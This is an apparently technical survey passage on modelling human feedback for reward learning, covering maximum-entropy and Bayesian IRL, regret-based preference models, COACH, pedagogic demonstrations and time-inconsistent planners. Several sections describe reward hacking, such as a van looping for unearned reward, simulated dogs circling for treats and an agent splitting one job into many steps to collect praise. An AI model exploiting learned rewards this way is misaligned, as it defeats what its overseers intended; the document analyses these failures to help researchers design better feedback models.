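| Path | Bayesian IRL | Maximum-entropy IRL | Bayesian IRL, with roadworks | Maximum-entropy IRL, with roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 50% | 33% | 50% | 42% |
| Town, first street | 25% | 33% | 37% | 42% |
| Town, second street | 25% | 33% | 13% | 16% |

Under Bayesian IRL, the roadworks do not affect the commuter's choice at the first junction, because the best town path still takes 30 minutes. Under maximum-entropy IRL, the commuter goes into town 58% of the time instead of 67%, because they might end up in the slow street.

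The choice of model also changes the inferred reward. Suppose that, before the roadworks, a commuter takes the motorway on half of the days. The motorway and the town are then equally attractive under Bayesian IRL, but under maximum-entropy IRL the motorway has an extra attraction worth log 2 (0.69), or about seven minutes of driving.

Neither model suits every case. Rawat and Rust note that Bayesian IRL favours paths with fewer branches, even when the total rewards are equal. Maximum-entropy IRL avoids this by treating the three paths alike, but this brings back the red and blue bus problem. If the two streets are nearly identical lanes on either side of a park, opening the second one should not draw commuters off the motorway, yet maximum-entropy IRL predicts that it will.

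### Where the maximum-entropy model comes from

Ziebart and colleagues started from the average features of the demonstrated behaviour, rather than from a theory of how people choose. They looked for the policy that reproduces those averages while assuming as little else as possible, which meant the policy with the highest entropy, $-\sum p \log p$. Entropy is largest when all the options are equally likely.

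Commuters in the example average 31.6 minutes during the roadworks. Many mixtures of the three paths give that average, and the one with the highest entropy is 42%, 42% and 16%, as in the last column of the table.

The algorithm finds the cost of time by repeated adjustment. It might start at a cost of zero, where each path has a probability of a third and the average trip takes 33.3 minutes. Real commuters have a shorter average trip, so the algorithm raises the cost of time. It then solves the soft Bellman equation again, working backwards from the destination, and follows the new policy forwards to get a new average. The averages match at a cost of 1 per 10 minutes. This is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, because the gradient of the log-likelihood is the difference between the demonstrators' average features and the model's.

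Ziebart's first version, from 2008, maximised the entropy of whole paths. When chance affects outcomes, path entropy includes the world's randomness as well as the demonstrator's, which makes the modelled demonstrator too risk-seeking. The 2010 version maximises causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this version the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

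The method has predicted real behaviour well. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart's group correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took on trips outside the training data. The IRL system for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But good predictions do not establish that drivers choose as the model assumes. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that human data differ observably from data generated from the standard models.

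### Rust's economic model

The economist John Rust had arrived at the same equations two decades earlier. His 1987 model of dynamic discrete choice extends McFadden's random utility model to decisions with later consequences. In Rust's model people always optimise, but they know things the observer does not. Each morning, every action $a$ has an extra reward $\varepsilon(a)$ that only the commuter can see. A delivery van blocking one of the streets, for example, might lower the extra reward for taking that street. The commuter takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$.

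Rust assumed that these shocks are independent Gumbel variables with mean zero and that new ones arrive at every step. The race between alarms then gives the same action probabilities as before. It also gives the soft Bellman equation. With $\beta = 1$, each action's alarm rings at rate $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and apart from a constant, the value of the winning action is minus the logarithm of the time until the first ring. The first ring comes at the combined rate $\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, so the average value of the winner is

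$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \big(Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)\big)\right] = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} = V(s)$$

For other values of $\beta$, the shocks are $1/\beta$ times as large.

In Rust's model, the 0.69 that the square adds to the value of the town road is a real benefit, because a commuter who can look at both streets and take the better one gains the equivalent of seven minutes, on average, over one who has to choose in advance. The 0.69 is also the entropy of an even choice between two streets. This is why, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* explains, a private shock to the reward and a bonus for entropy produce the same choice rule.

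The explanation of the noise matters if the city closes one of the streets. Rust's commuter then loses the equivalent of about four minutes a day, rather than seven, because the motorway is still available. If the commuter's randomness were only error, as in Bayesian IRL, the commuter would lose nothing, because the two streets were equally good. Rawat and Rust favour the economists' explanation over an entropy bonus because it is unclear why people would care how random their own behaviour is.

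Economists usually estimate the model with two nested loops. The outer loop goes through candidate reward functions, and for each one the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation and computes the probability of the observed choices under it. For the manager with the bus engine, the unknowns would be the cost of a new engine and the earnings at each mileage. Researchers usually fix the discount factor in advance and assume that people's beliefs about what follows each action match the real frequencies.

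Recent applications go beyond engines. Lee, Sudhir and Wang studied readers of serialised fiction, who weigh the price of the next episode against the pleasure of continuing the story. They estimate that it is better to charge for the most gripping episodes and give away the weaker ones. In a study of tennis, Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong took the reward as known, since servers want to win the game. Instead of the reward, they estimated what professional players believe about the effect of serving in each direction.

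Predicting the result of a field experiment is a harder test of a model than fitting past choices. Todd and Wolpin estimated a structural model using only an experiment's control group, and the model accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. This is good evidence that such models can capture something stable about people, at least when their assumptions are approximately right.

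### Inverse planning

Cognitive scientists use the same mathematics to model the person who watches. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people understand an action by working out which goal would make it a sensible plan:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

A driver is following a colleague's car and thinks the colleague is equally likely to be going to work or to a bakery on the square. People going to work turn towards the town two times in three, and people going to the bakery do so 95% of the time. When the colleague turns towards the town, the probability that they are going to the bakery rises from 50% to 59%. If the colleague then drives past the bakery, which only 5% of people going there would do, that probability falls to 7%.

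Later work in this tradition, which Rawat and Rust also survey, infers beliefs along with goals. Suppose the colleague parks outside the bakery on a day when it is closed. Ordinary IRL assumes that the colleague's beliefs are correct, so it would have to explain the trip by assigning reward to visiting a closed bakery. An observer who allows for false beliefs concludes that the colleague wanted bread and did not know the opening hours.

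Inverse planning is a theory of how people interpret each other, so it could describe observers correctly even if people plan badly. But a developer who uses IRL to learn someone's values needs the planning model to be approximately true of that person.

### Reward-rational choice

The framework of Jeon and colleagues, which treats feedback as a choice from a list of options, extends noisy choice beyond demonstrations. Call the list $\mathcal{C}$, and let the grounding function $\psi$ map each option to one or more courses of action $\xi$ for the robot. The person's choice $c^*$ then follows the Boltzmann rule:

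$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

The expectation is there because one choice, such as a spoken instruction, can correspond to many courses of action.

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What each choice corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
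| Demonstration | any course of action | that course of action |
| Comparison | either of two courses of action | that course of action |
| Correction | any push on the robot's arm | the planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | pressing it or doing nothing | stopping there, or carrying on |
| Instruction | any relevant sentence | every course of action that fits the sentence, with equal probability |
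| State of a room | any state the room could be in | the past behaviour that would have led to it |

For demonstrations, the formula makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In the commute example, each of the three paths has probability one third when all take 30 minutes, the same as in maximum-entropy IRL.

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and its owner can press an off switch to stop it. Stopping has a reward of 0. The program assigns equal probability to crossing being bad, with a reward of −2, and being fine, with a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the owner would press the switch 88% of the time if crossing is bad and 27% of the time if it is fine. A press therefore raises the probability that crossing is bad from 50% to 77%.

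If the owner does nothing, the probability falls to 14%, but this is only correct if the owner was watching. An owner in another room didn't have the option of pressing the switch, and a program that assumes otherwise will learn from the owner's inaction as if it were a choice.

The other instructions a person could have given help show what the chosen one means. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but an owner who wanted that would probably have said so. By comparing the sentence with others the owner could have used, the program can infer that the robot should still go somewhere.

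If pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the program can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues simulated this in small grid worlds. Demonstrations were more informative at first, when the program knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for refining its estimate. Chatbot developers also use example answers first and comparisons afterwards, but a result from grids with three colour features is weak evidence about language.

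Jeon and colleagues also point out that people choose which type of feedback to give. An owner who switches the robot off could have nudged its arm instead, so the program can infer that a nudge would not have been enough.

### Someone who settles for good enough

The Boltzmann rule needs a justification, since people could be imperfect in many other ways. Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. They model this as a person whose average reward falls short of the best possible by some amount $\varepsilon$, here a fixed number and not one of Rust's shocks. Many probability distributions have that average, and Jeon and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy:

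$$\max_p \; -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c p(c)\,r(c) = r_{\max} - \varepsilon, \quad \sum_c p(c) = 1$$

Give the first constraint a multiplier $\beta$ and the second a multiplier $\mu$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(c)$ to zero gives

$$-\log p(c) - 1 + \beta\,r(c) + \mu = 0$$

so $p(c)$ is proportional to $e^{\beta r(c)}$, which is Boltzmann choice. The rationality parameter is now tied to the shortfall. For three answers A, B and C with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, random choice falls short by 1 on average and has $\beta = 0$. A shortfall of 0.42 corresponds to $\beta = 1$, and a shortfall of 0.15 to $\beta = 2$.

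Simon's idea and Boltzmann choice can predict different behaviour, although Jeon and colleagues conclude that they are equivalent. Suppose a rater accepts any answer with a reward of at least 1, and takes the first acceptable one in a randomly ordered list. The rater chooses A half the time, B half the time and C never, for an average reward of 1.5. The Boltzmann model with the same average predicts 62%, 27% and 12%. The derivation is sound for a modeller who knows only someone's average reward, but it doesn't justify ignoring further evidence about how they choose.

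### Written answers as demonstrations

People who write example answers for a chatbot are demonstrators too. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to copy these answers by raising the probability of each successive token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved that ordinary fine-tuning is a special case of IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys IRL for language models.

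In their proof, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The next state is then certain, and there is no discounting. With $\beta = 1$, the soft Bellman equation gives

$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If we add these terms over a whole answer, all the values cancel except the prompt's. The log-probability of an answer is therefore its total reward minus the value of the prompt, which is the same for every answer. Likewise, in the commute during the roadworks, the paths have rewards of −3, −3 and −4 and log-probabilities of −0.86, −0.86 and −1.86. The log-probabilities differ by the same amounts as the rewards, so a program that had only learned to copy the commuters would already contain the differences in reward.

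Li and colleagues used this to train models further without new demonstrations. They rewarded each token by how much its log-probability had risen between the halfway point and the end of fine-tuning. In one test, they changed an overtime rate of 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution to a wage problem. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens barely changed.

After further training on this reward, four language models beat their fine-tuned versions in 55% to 67% of comparisons across three sets of prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without subtracting the halfway model's log-probabilities, the trained models lost most of their comparisons, because log-probabilities are never positive and short answers therefore tend to score best.

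The results show that a fine-tuned model contains a useful training signal, but calling it a reward can suggest that it captures what the person wanted. Rawat and Rust point out that the log-probability of each action always works as a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly, whatever the person wanted. Li and colleagues' training data also included answers written by other language models, so the signal partly reflects how those models tend to write. If the example answers contain needless caveats, a reward recovered from them will give higher scores to answers that do the same.

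## Feedback as a judgement of decisions and a way of teaching

In the models so far, people favour whatever brings more reward, apart from some noise. This section covers models in which people judge how well someone acted, often in order to teach. A driving instructor, for example, objects when a pupil runs a red light, even if nobody is coming and the pupil saves a minute. The instructor may also praise a clumsy but timely stop in the third lesson and complain about the same stop in the thirtieth.

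### Three ways to score a stretch of behaviour

Researchers who train robots often show people two short clips and ask which one is better. Each clip is a segment $\xi$, which runs through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ with an action $a_t$ at each step. The standard model scores a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards in it:

$$\text{partial return}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

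The log odds of preferring one clip are then the difference between the two scores. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, kept this logistic rule but replaced the score with regret. Let $V^*$ and $Q^*$ be the state and action values for someone who acts optimally from then on. Then

$$\text{regret}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

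Each term is the expected reward that an action gave up compared with the best action available, and people prefer the clip with less regret. A third score, the change in expected return, adds what the segment earned to the difference between the prospects at its end and at its start:

$$\text{change}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

If chance plays no part, the values of the states in between cancel, so the change in expected return is exactly minus the regret. Otherwise, the change also includes good and bad luck, which regret leaves out.

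An example adapted from Knox and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose a lottery ticket gains 9 or loses 10 with equal probability. Buying it loses 0.5 on average, so the best decision is not to buy. For an example without luck, suppose a delivery van loses 1 for every step until it reaches its destination.

| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
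| Ticket that wins | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Ticket that loses | −10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Two steps towards the destination | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −4 | 4 |

Partial return and the change in expected return both predict that people almost always prefer the winning ticket to no ticket, while regret predicts that they prefer no ticket 62% of the time. For the van, partial return predicts an even split between the two clips, and the other two scores predict that people choose the van heading the right way 98% of the time.

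### What comparisons by regret reveal

Suppose people compare all possible segments of some length by regret, and an observer has unlimited data. Knox and colleagues proved that any reward function that fits these comparisons as well as possible has the same optimal policies as the true one, even if the observer must also infer the discount factor. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The optimal segments therefore tie for the top of the ranking, and they reveal which actions are optimal in each state. A reward function that reproduces the ranking must put the same segments at the top, so it has the same optimal actions. The proof works with or without noise in the choices.

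Partial return offers no such guarantee, and Knox and colleagues give three cases where it fails.

- If people choose without noise, they rank the winning ticket above no ticket, and no ticket above the losing one, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But buying is a mistake at 9 and the right decision at 11. Noisy choices would help here, because their frequencies carry information about the sizes of the rewards.
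- If a task can end sooner or later, a constant added to every step can change the best policy without changing any comparison between segments of equal length. Adding 2 per step turns the van's cost of 1 into a gain of 1, and the van then does best by never arriving.
- If each segment is a single step, the discount factor has no effect on the comparisons, although it can determine which policy is best. Developers of chatbots usually collect comparisons of this kind.

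The theorem requires the rater to recognise optimal behaviour on sight, which is demanding. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the requirement to the assumption in inverse reinforcement learning that demonstrators act almost optimally. The guarantee also covers only the optimal policies, so two reward functions that pass the test may still have different optimal actions in a different environment.

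### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested which score fits real people by recruiting participants online and teaching them a simple game. A van moves around a 10 × 10 grid, where reaching the destination earns \$50, hitting a sheep costs \$50, and each step costs \$1 or \$2 depending on the road surface. Coins add \$1 and roadblocks subtract \$1. Participants drove the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues removed people who had misunderstood the game, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

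The regret model predicted these comparisons better. Its average loss on held-out data was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for tossing a coin. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave, so neither model predicts individual answers well. This may be partly because Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to find. In a separate test, they held the difference in partial return constant and found that people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

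Knox and colleagues also used the comparisons to learn reward functions. With several hundred comparisons or more, both the regret model and the partial return model produced near-optimal driving almost every time. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret model succeeded more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of clips purely to improve the partial return model's performance, and without that batch it did worse than random driving.

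The game involved no chance, so the experiment could not separate regret from the change in expected return. It shows that people care about where a clip begins and ends, but it does not show whether they would judge a decision by how good it was or by how it happened to turn out. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on how an experimenter trains them and asks the question.

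### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that training which assumes partial return works at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. The optimal advantage of an action is

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other, so the regret of a segment is minus the sum of its advantages. A program that assumes people choose by partial return fits a function whose sums over segments explain their choices. If people instead choose by regret, this function estimates the advantage, but the program treats it as a reward.

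This mistake does no harm if the estimate is perfect. The highest "reward" available in every state is then zero, so the best possible total is also zero, and a policy reaches it by always taking an optimal action. Learning can even become easier, because the immediate reward already shows whether an action was optimal.

Errors in the estimated advantage can cause bad behaviour when the estimate is used as a reward. For the van, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Suppose the estimate is 1.5 too high everywhere, which comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect. Driving one step forwards and one step back then earns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the van can collect reward forever by repeating this. An estimate that is too low can make a system end a task that it should continue. A program that takes the action with the highest estimated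 advantage avoids both problems, because a constant error doesn't change which action that is.

Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the estimate in 1,080 simulated runs. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the total "reward" around the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. They also found that including clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for each extra step, partly fixes the problem by keeping the estimate close to its proper zero point.

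Contrastive preference learning avoids the confusion by never estimating a reward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of an action is $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. The difference in the exponent is the advantage, so $A(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Substituting this into the regret model gives a loss for the policy itself, with $+$ for the preferred clip and $-$ for the other:

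$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\right)\right]$$

Training raises the probability of the actions in the preferred segment relative to those in the other segment. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so training cannot add the same constant to every advantage. Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation is the special case of this method in which each segment is one step long and both start from the same state.

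In simulated robot-arm tasks, with one comparison for every two clips, the method beat earlier ones on five tasks out of six. When learning from images, it trained 1.6 times faster than a method that first learns a reward, with less than a quarter of the parameters. But Hejna and colleagues generated these comparisons from estimated regret, so the results are weak evidence of how the method performs with human feedback. With 100 or 500 human comparisons of simulated walking robots, the method scored 109 on one dataset and 48 on another, while the reward-learning method scored 89 and 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the second dataset followed fixed rules instead of judging by regret. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the same method.

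### Praise and punishment during learning

People can also give feedback while a system is still learning, by praising or punishing each action. In 2009, Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, which treats each signal as a sample of a fixed reward for the latest action. The learner predicts this reward and takes the action with the highest predicted value. It does not add up future rewards, because the trainer has presumably already considered the action's consequences.

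TAMER requires people to give an action the same feedback regardless of how the learner usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. For two rounds, participants saw a dog that was bad, alright or good at the task. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow route. Participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

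| Earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The step earned mild praise from people who had seen a bad dog, and criticism from the rest. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as the advantage over the learner's current policy $\pi$:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Regret compares an action with the best one, while this formula compares it with what the learner usually does. This explains why trainers praise a mediocre action early on and criticise it later, and why praise fades once a good action becomes routine. But the formula does not fully fit the table. A dog that repeats its alright behaviour is doing no better or worse than usual, so its rating should be near zero, but people rated it negatively. Perhaps they compared the dog's behaviour partly with its past behaviour and partly with the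 ideal.

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, COACH, uses each signal $f$ to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly:

$$\Delta\theta \propto f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. If the feedback $f$ equals the advantage on average, these updates follow the gradient of expected reward and lead to a local optimum.

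A test on a small wheeled robot shows why the interpretation of feedback matters. The trainer first gave many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then rewarded driving forwards near a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once more. Under TAMER, the robot then drove off, because a single reward was smaller than the earlier burst and lowered the predicted reward for staying. COACH avoids this problem because any positive signal strengthens the behaviour. COACH learned all five behaviours in the study, each in less than two minutes, while TAMER learned three. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used strategies that suit COACH. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the algorithm to neural networks that learn from images in Minecraft.

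### Signals or incentives

A dog owner who gives a biscuit could mean "you get more of these if you do that again" or "that was right". *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to distinguish these two meanings, which asked people to teach virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. If the owner rewards every step along the path, a dog that treats biscuits as a sign of what is right learns the route, while a dog that tries to get as many biscuits as possible learns to walk back and forth, because the biscuits stop once it enters the house.

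In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 single moves by different dogs on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. For 36 of them, the ratings contained a loop that a dog could exploit for a net gain, even by the participant's own account of what dogs prefer. With each move scored between −1 and 1, a six-move circuit along the path and back through the garden earned an average of 1.20. The result hardly changed in a second group of 80, whether the scale used only physical treatment, such as rubs and taps, or only praise and scolding.

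The participants gave feedback in different ways. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, as if marking where the dog may go. A program that treats every reward as a sign of a correct action would misinterpret the second group's feedback.

Ho and colleagues then had 180 people train dogs that learned from their feedback. Some dogs tried to infer the intended behaviour, and others tried to collect as much reward as possible. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the inferring dogs consistently learned to enter the house. The others circled to collect rewards, and their trainers kept rewarding the intermediate steps. A simulated teacher that withheld those rewards could teach every kind of dog. These were short sessions with imaginary animals, and people might adapt with more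 practice. Still, they kept using rewards as signals even while they watched this fail, which is strong evidence that people signal by default. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* adds that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the message.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

Demonstrators can teach too. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that watches someone walk through a park to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal person simply takes a good route, while a pedagogic person picks a route that helps the robot learn. In their model, the pedagogic person chooses a demonstration $d$ in proportion to how strongly it would lead a literal robot to the true reward $r$:

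$$P_{\text{literal}}(d \mid r) \propto e^{r(d)}, \qquad P_{\text{pedagogic}}(d \mid r) \propto P_{\text{literal robot}}(r \mid d)$$

Suppose grass and pavement are equally good routes when grass is allowed, and people never walk on forbidden grass. The robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, the probability falls to a third. A pedagogic person would walk on allowed grass 75% of the time to show that it is allowed, so a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic lowers the probability to a fifth.

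It is tempting to build robots that expect to be taught, but Milli and Dragan proved that this is the riskier assumption. They score each pairing of person and robot by how well the two do together. Let $U$ be that score, with two letters below it. The first letter shows whether the person is pedagogic (P) or literal (L), and the second shows which kind of person the robot assumes:

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

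The outer inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because, with a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one. So assuming that a literal person is pedagogic is never better than assuming that a pedagogic person is literal.

Milli and Dragan tested this with coloured-grid demonstrations from 60 people, half of whom knew that a learner would watch. The literal robot was more accurate for both groups, although the difference was not statistically significant for those trying to teach. One reason is that people teach to different degrees. The pedagogic model fit better for only 70% of those asked to teach.

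The pedagogic model nevertheless predicted the teaching group's behaviour better. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can predict behaviour better but infer rewards worse, because its extra accuracy may come from details that give no information about the reward. In their example of nine observations, one model gives the behaviour four times the probability that another does, but inference with it gives the true hidden values a lower probability, 0.125 against 0.148.

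People also teach AI systems, even when doing so costs them money. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. In five experiments, people who knew that their answers would train an AI proposer changed their behaviour to make it propose fair splits, even if they could not benefit directly. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. GovTech reports that participants still played the same way two or three days later, after researchers had told them that they were no longer training anything.

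A program that treats these rejections as ordinary choices will overestimate how much money people would give up for fairness in everyday life. Suppose someone normally rejects a low offer 40% of the time, but rejects it 60% of the time when training an AI. The log odds of rejection rise by 0.81, and the program would attribute the whole increase to dislike of the offer. This need not be a mistake if the developer wants to know how people think an AI should behave. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman et al., 2025) describes it as an open question whether the change comes from intuitive social norms or deliberate calculation.

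### Chatbot answers and long agent tasks

For comparisons between single answers, regret and the standard model make the same predictions. Both answers follow the same prompt $x$, and the interaction ends after either one. The value of the prompt therefore cancels:

$$\big[V^*(x) - r(x,y_B)\big] - \big[V^*(x) - r(x,y_A)\big] = r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)$$

The same cancellation removes any effect of what the rater expects from the current chatbot. It does not occur when the rater scores each reply separately, such as with a thumbs-up. An honest "nobody knows" may be the best possible reply to an unanswerable question, so it has no regret even though it has little reward. Users may also give a thumbs-up to an average answer from a chatbot they expect to be poor, but not to a similar answer after the chatbot improves.

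Even in a simple comparison, a rater who wants to teach the model may choose the answer that sets a better example over the one that would help this user more. The Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish a choice made to teach from one made to help the user.

The models predict different preferences when a conversation lasts more than one turn. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter without naming the job. A generic letter earns a reward of 1 now and 1 later, after corrections. A question about the job earns nothing now but leads to a letter worth 3. A rater who judges by this turn's reward prefers the generic letter 73% of the time, while one who judges by regret prefers the question equally often. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that developers typically trained chatbots to maximise the learned score of each turn, as if later turns did not matter. This is hard to justify if the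 score is a reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, because the rater has already taken the later turns into account.

Luck also affects how an agent's long tasks turn out. Suppose two coding agents each move a company's database to a new server. One makes a backup first, which lowers its return by 1. The other skips the backup and takes a 5% risk of losing 100, but nothing goes wrong. A rater who judges by partial return or by the change in expected return chooses the lucky agent 73% of the time. But the lucky agent has a regret of 4, because it accepted an expected loss of 5 to save 1, so a rater who judges decisions chooses the careful agent 98% of the time. Developers who assume that raters score outcomes would wrongly infer from those choices that raters value backups for their own sake.

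An advantage learned this way also depends on the setting. If the company later installs automatic backups, the learned scores will still penalise an agent for skipping its own. With a reward function that penalises both making backups and losing data, the agent could work out that it can stop. A different problem arises when users praise every useful step and training adds up the praise, because an agent can then earn more by splitting one job into ten small steps.

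Raters are also least likely to know the best decision in long tasks. A rater who estimates the risk of losing the data at 0.1% instead of 5% expects a loss of only 0.1 from skipping the backup. Under the same regret formula, that rater prefers the careless agent 71% of the time.

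## People as biased planners and choosers

Random errors tend to cancel out as feedback accumulates, but systematic errors do not. Cognitive scientists and behavioural economists have documented many systematic errors, and argue that a feedback model should represent them instead of treating them as noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A noisy-choice model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

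### Temptation and time

The standard model uses a constant discount factor, but people often discount steeply over the first few days and gently after that. Hyperbolic discounting captures this by giving a reward $r$ at delay $d$ a present value of

$$\frac{r}{1+kd}$$

where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. Suppose $k$ is 1 per day, and someone can have either \$100 or, one day later, \$110.

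| Days until the \$100 | Present value of \$100 | Present value of \$110 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | \$110 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 | either |
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 | \$100 |

This person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind in the last nine days. No constant discount factor $\gamma$ can produce this reversal, because the later payment would always be worth $1.1\gamma$ times the earlier one, however far away the payments are.

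Whether people foresee the reversal also matters. Evans and colleagues write the value of an action at delay $d$ as

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

where $a'$ is the action the person expects to take next. A naive planner expects to choose $a'$ by today's preferences, with the delay at $d+1$. A sophisticated planner knows that the delay will be zero when the moment comes.

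Suppose a vegetarian café has a reward of 10 and a doughnut shop a reward of 5, with $k = 1$ per step. The café is five steps from home, and the route passes the shop after three. At home, the café is worth 10/6, or 1.67, and the doughnuts 5/4, or 1.25, so the naive planner sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnuts are worth 5 and the café only 3.33, so the naive planner goes in. The sophisticated planner predicts that it would do the same and takes a six-step route that avoids the shop, since 10/7, or 1.43, is still more than 1.25. Both planners value the café twice as much as the doughnuts, but ordinary IRL would infer that the naive planner prefers doughnuts and that the sophisticated planner finds walking rewarding.

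Evans and colleagues infer the preference and the bias together. They describe a person by a reward function, a set of beliefs, a value of $k$, a noise level and a type (naive, sophisticated or consistent), then apply Bayes' rule to all the combinations. In one test, a character ate at a doughnut shop on two trips and took the long way round to the café on a third. The model assigned a 59% probability to the character preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the third trip to noise.

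Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the character preferred the café, which is too close to half to count as strong support. In another experiment, 120 people were told that a character usually went to the café and knew which places were open. They rated temptation as the best explanation for both a lapse and a detour. These experiments show that people explain behaviour partly by biases. They cannot show that the model is right about anyone's values, because the characters were drawings on a grid and had no values to compare with the model's inferences.

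### Short horizons and wrong beliefs

Someone who looks only a few steps ahead is a myopic planner. With a horizon of $h$ steps, the action value is

$$Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_{h-1}(s',a'), \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

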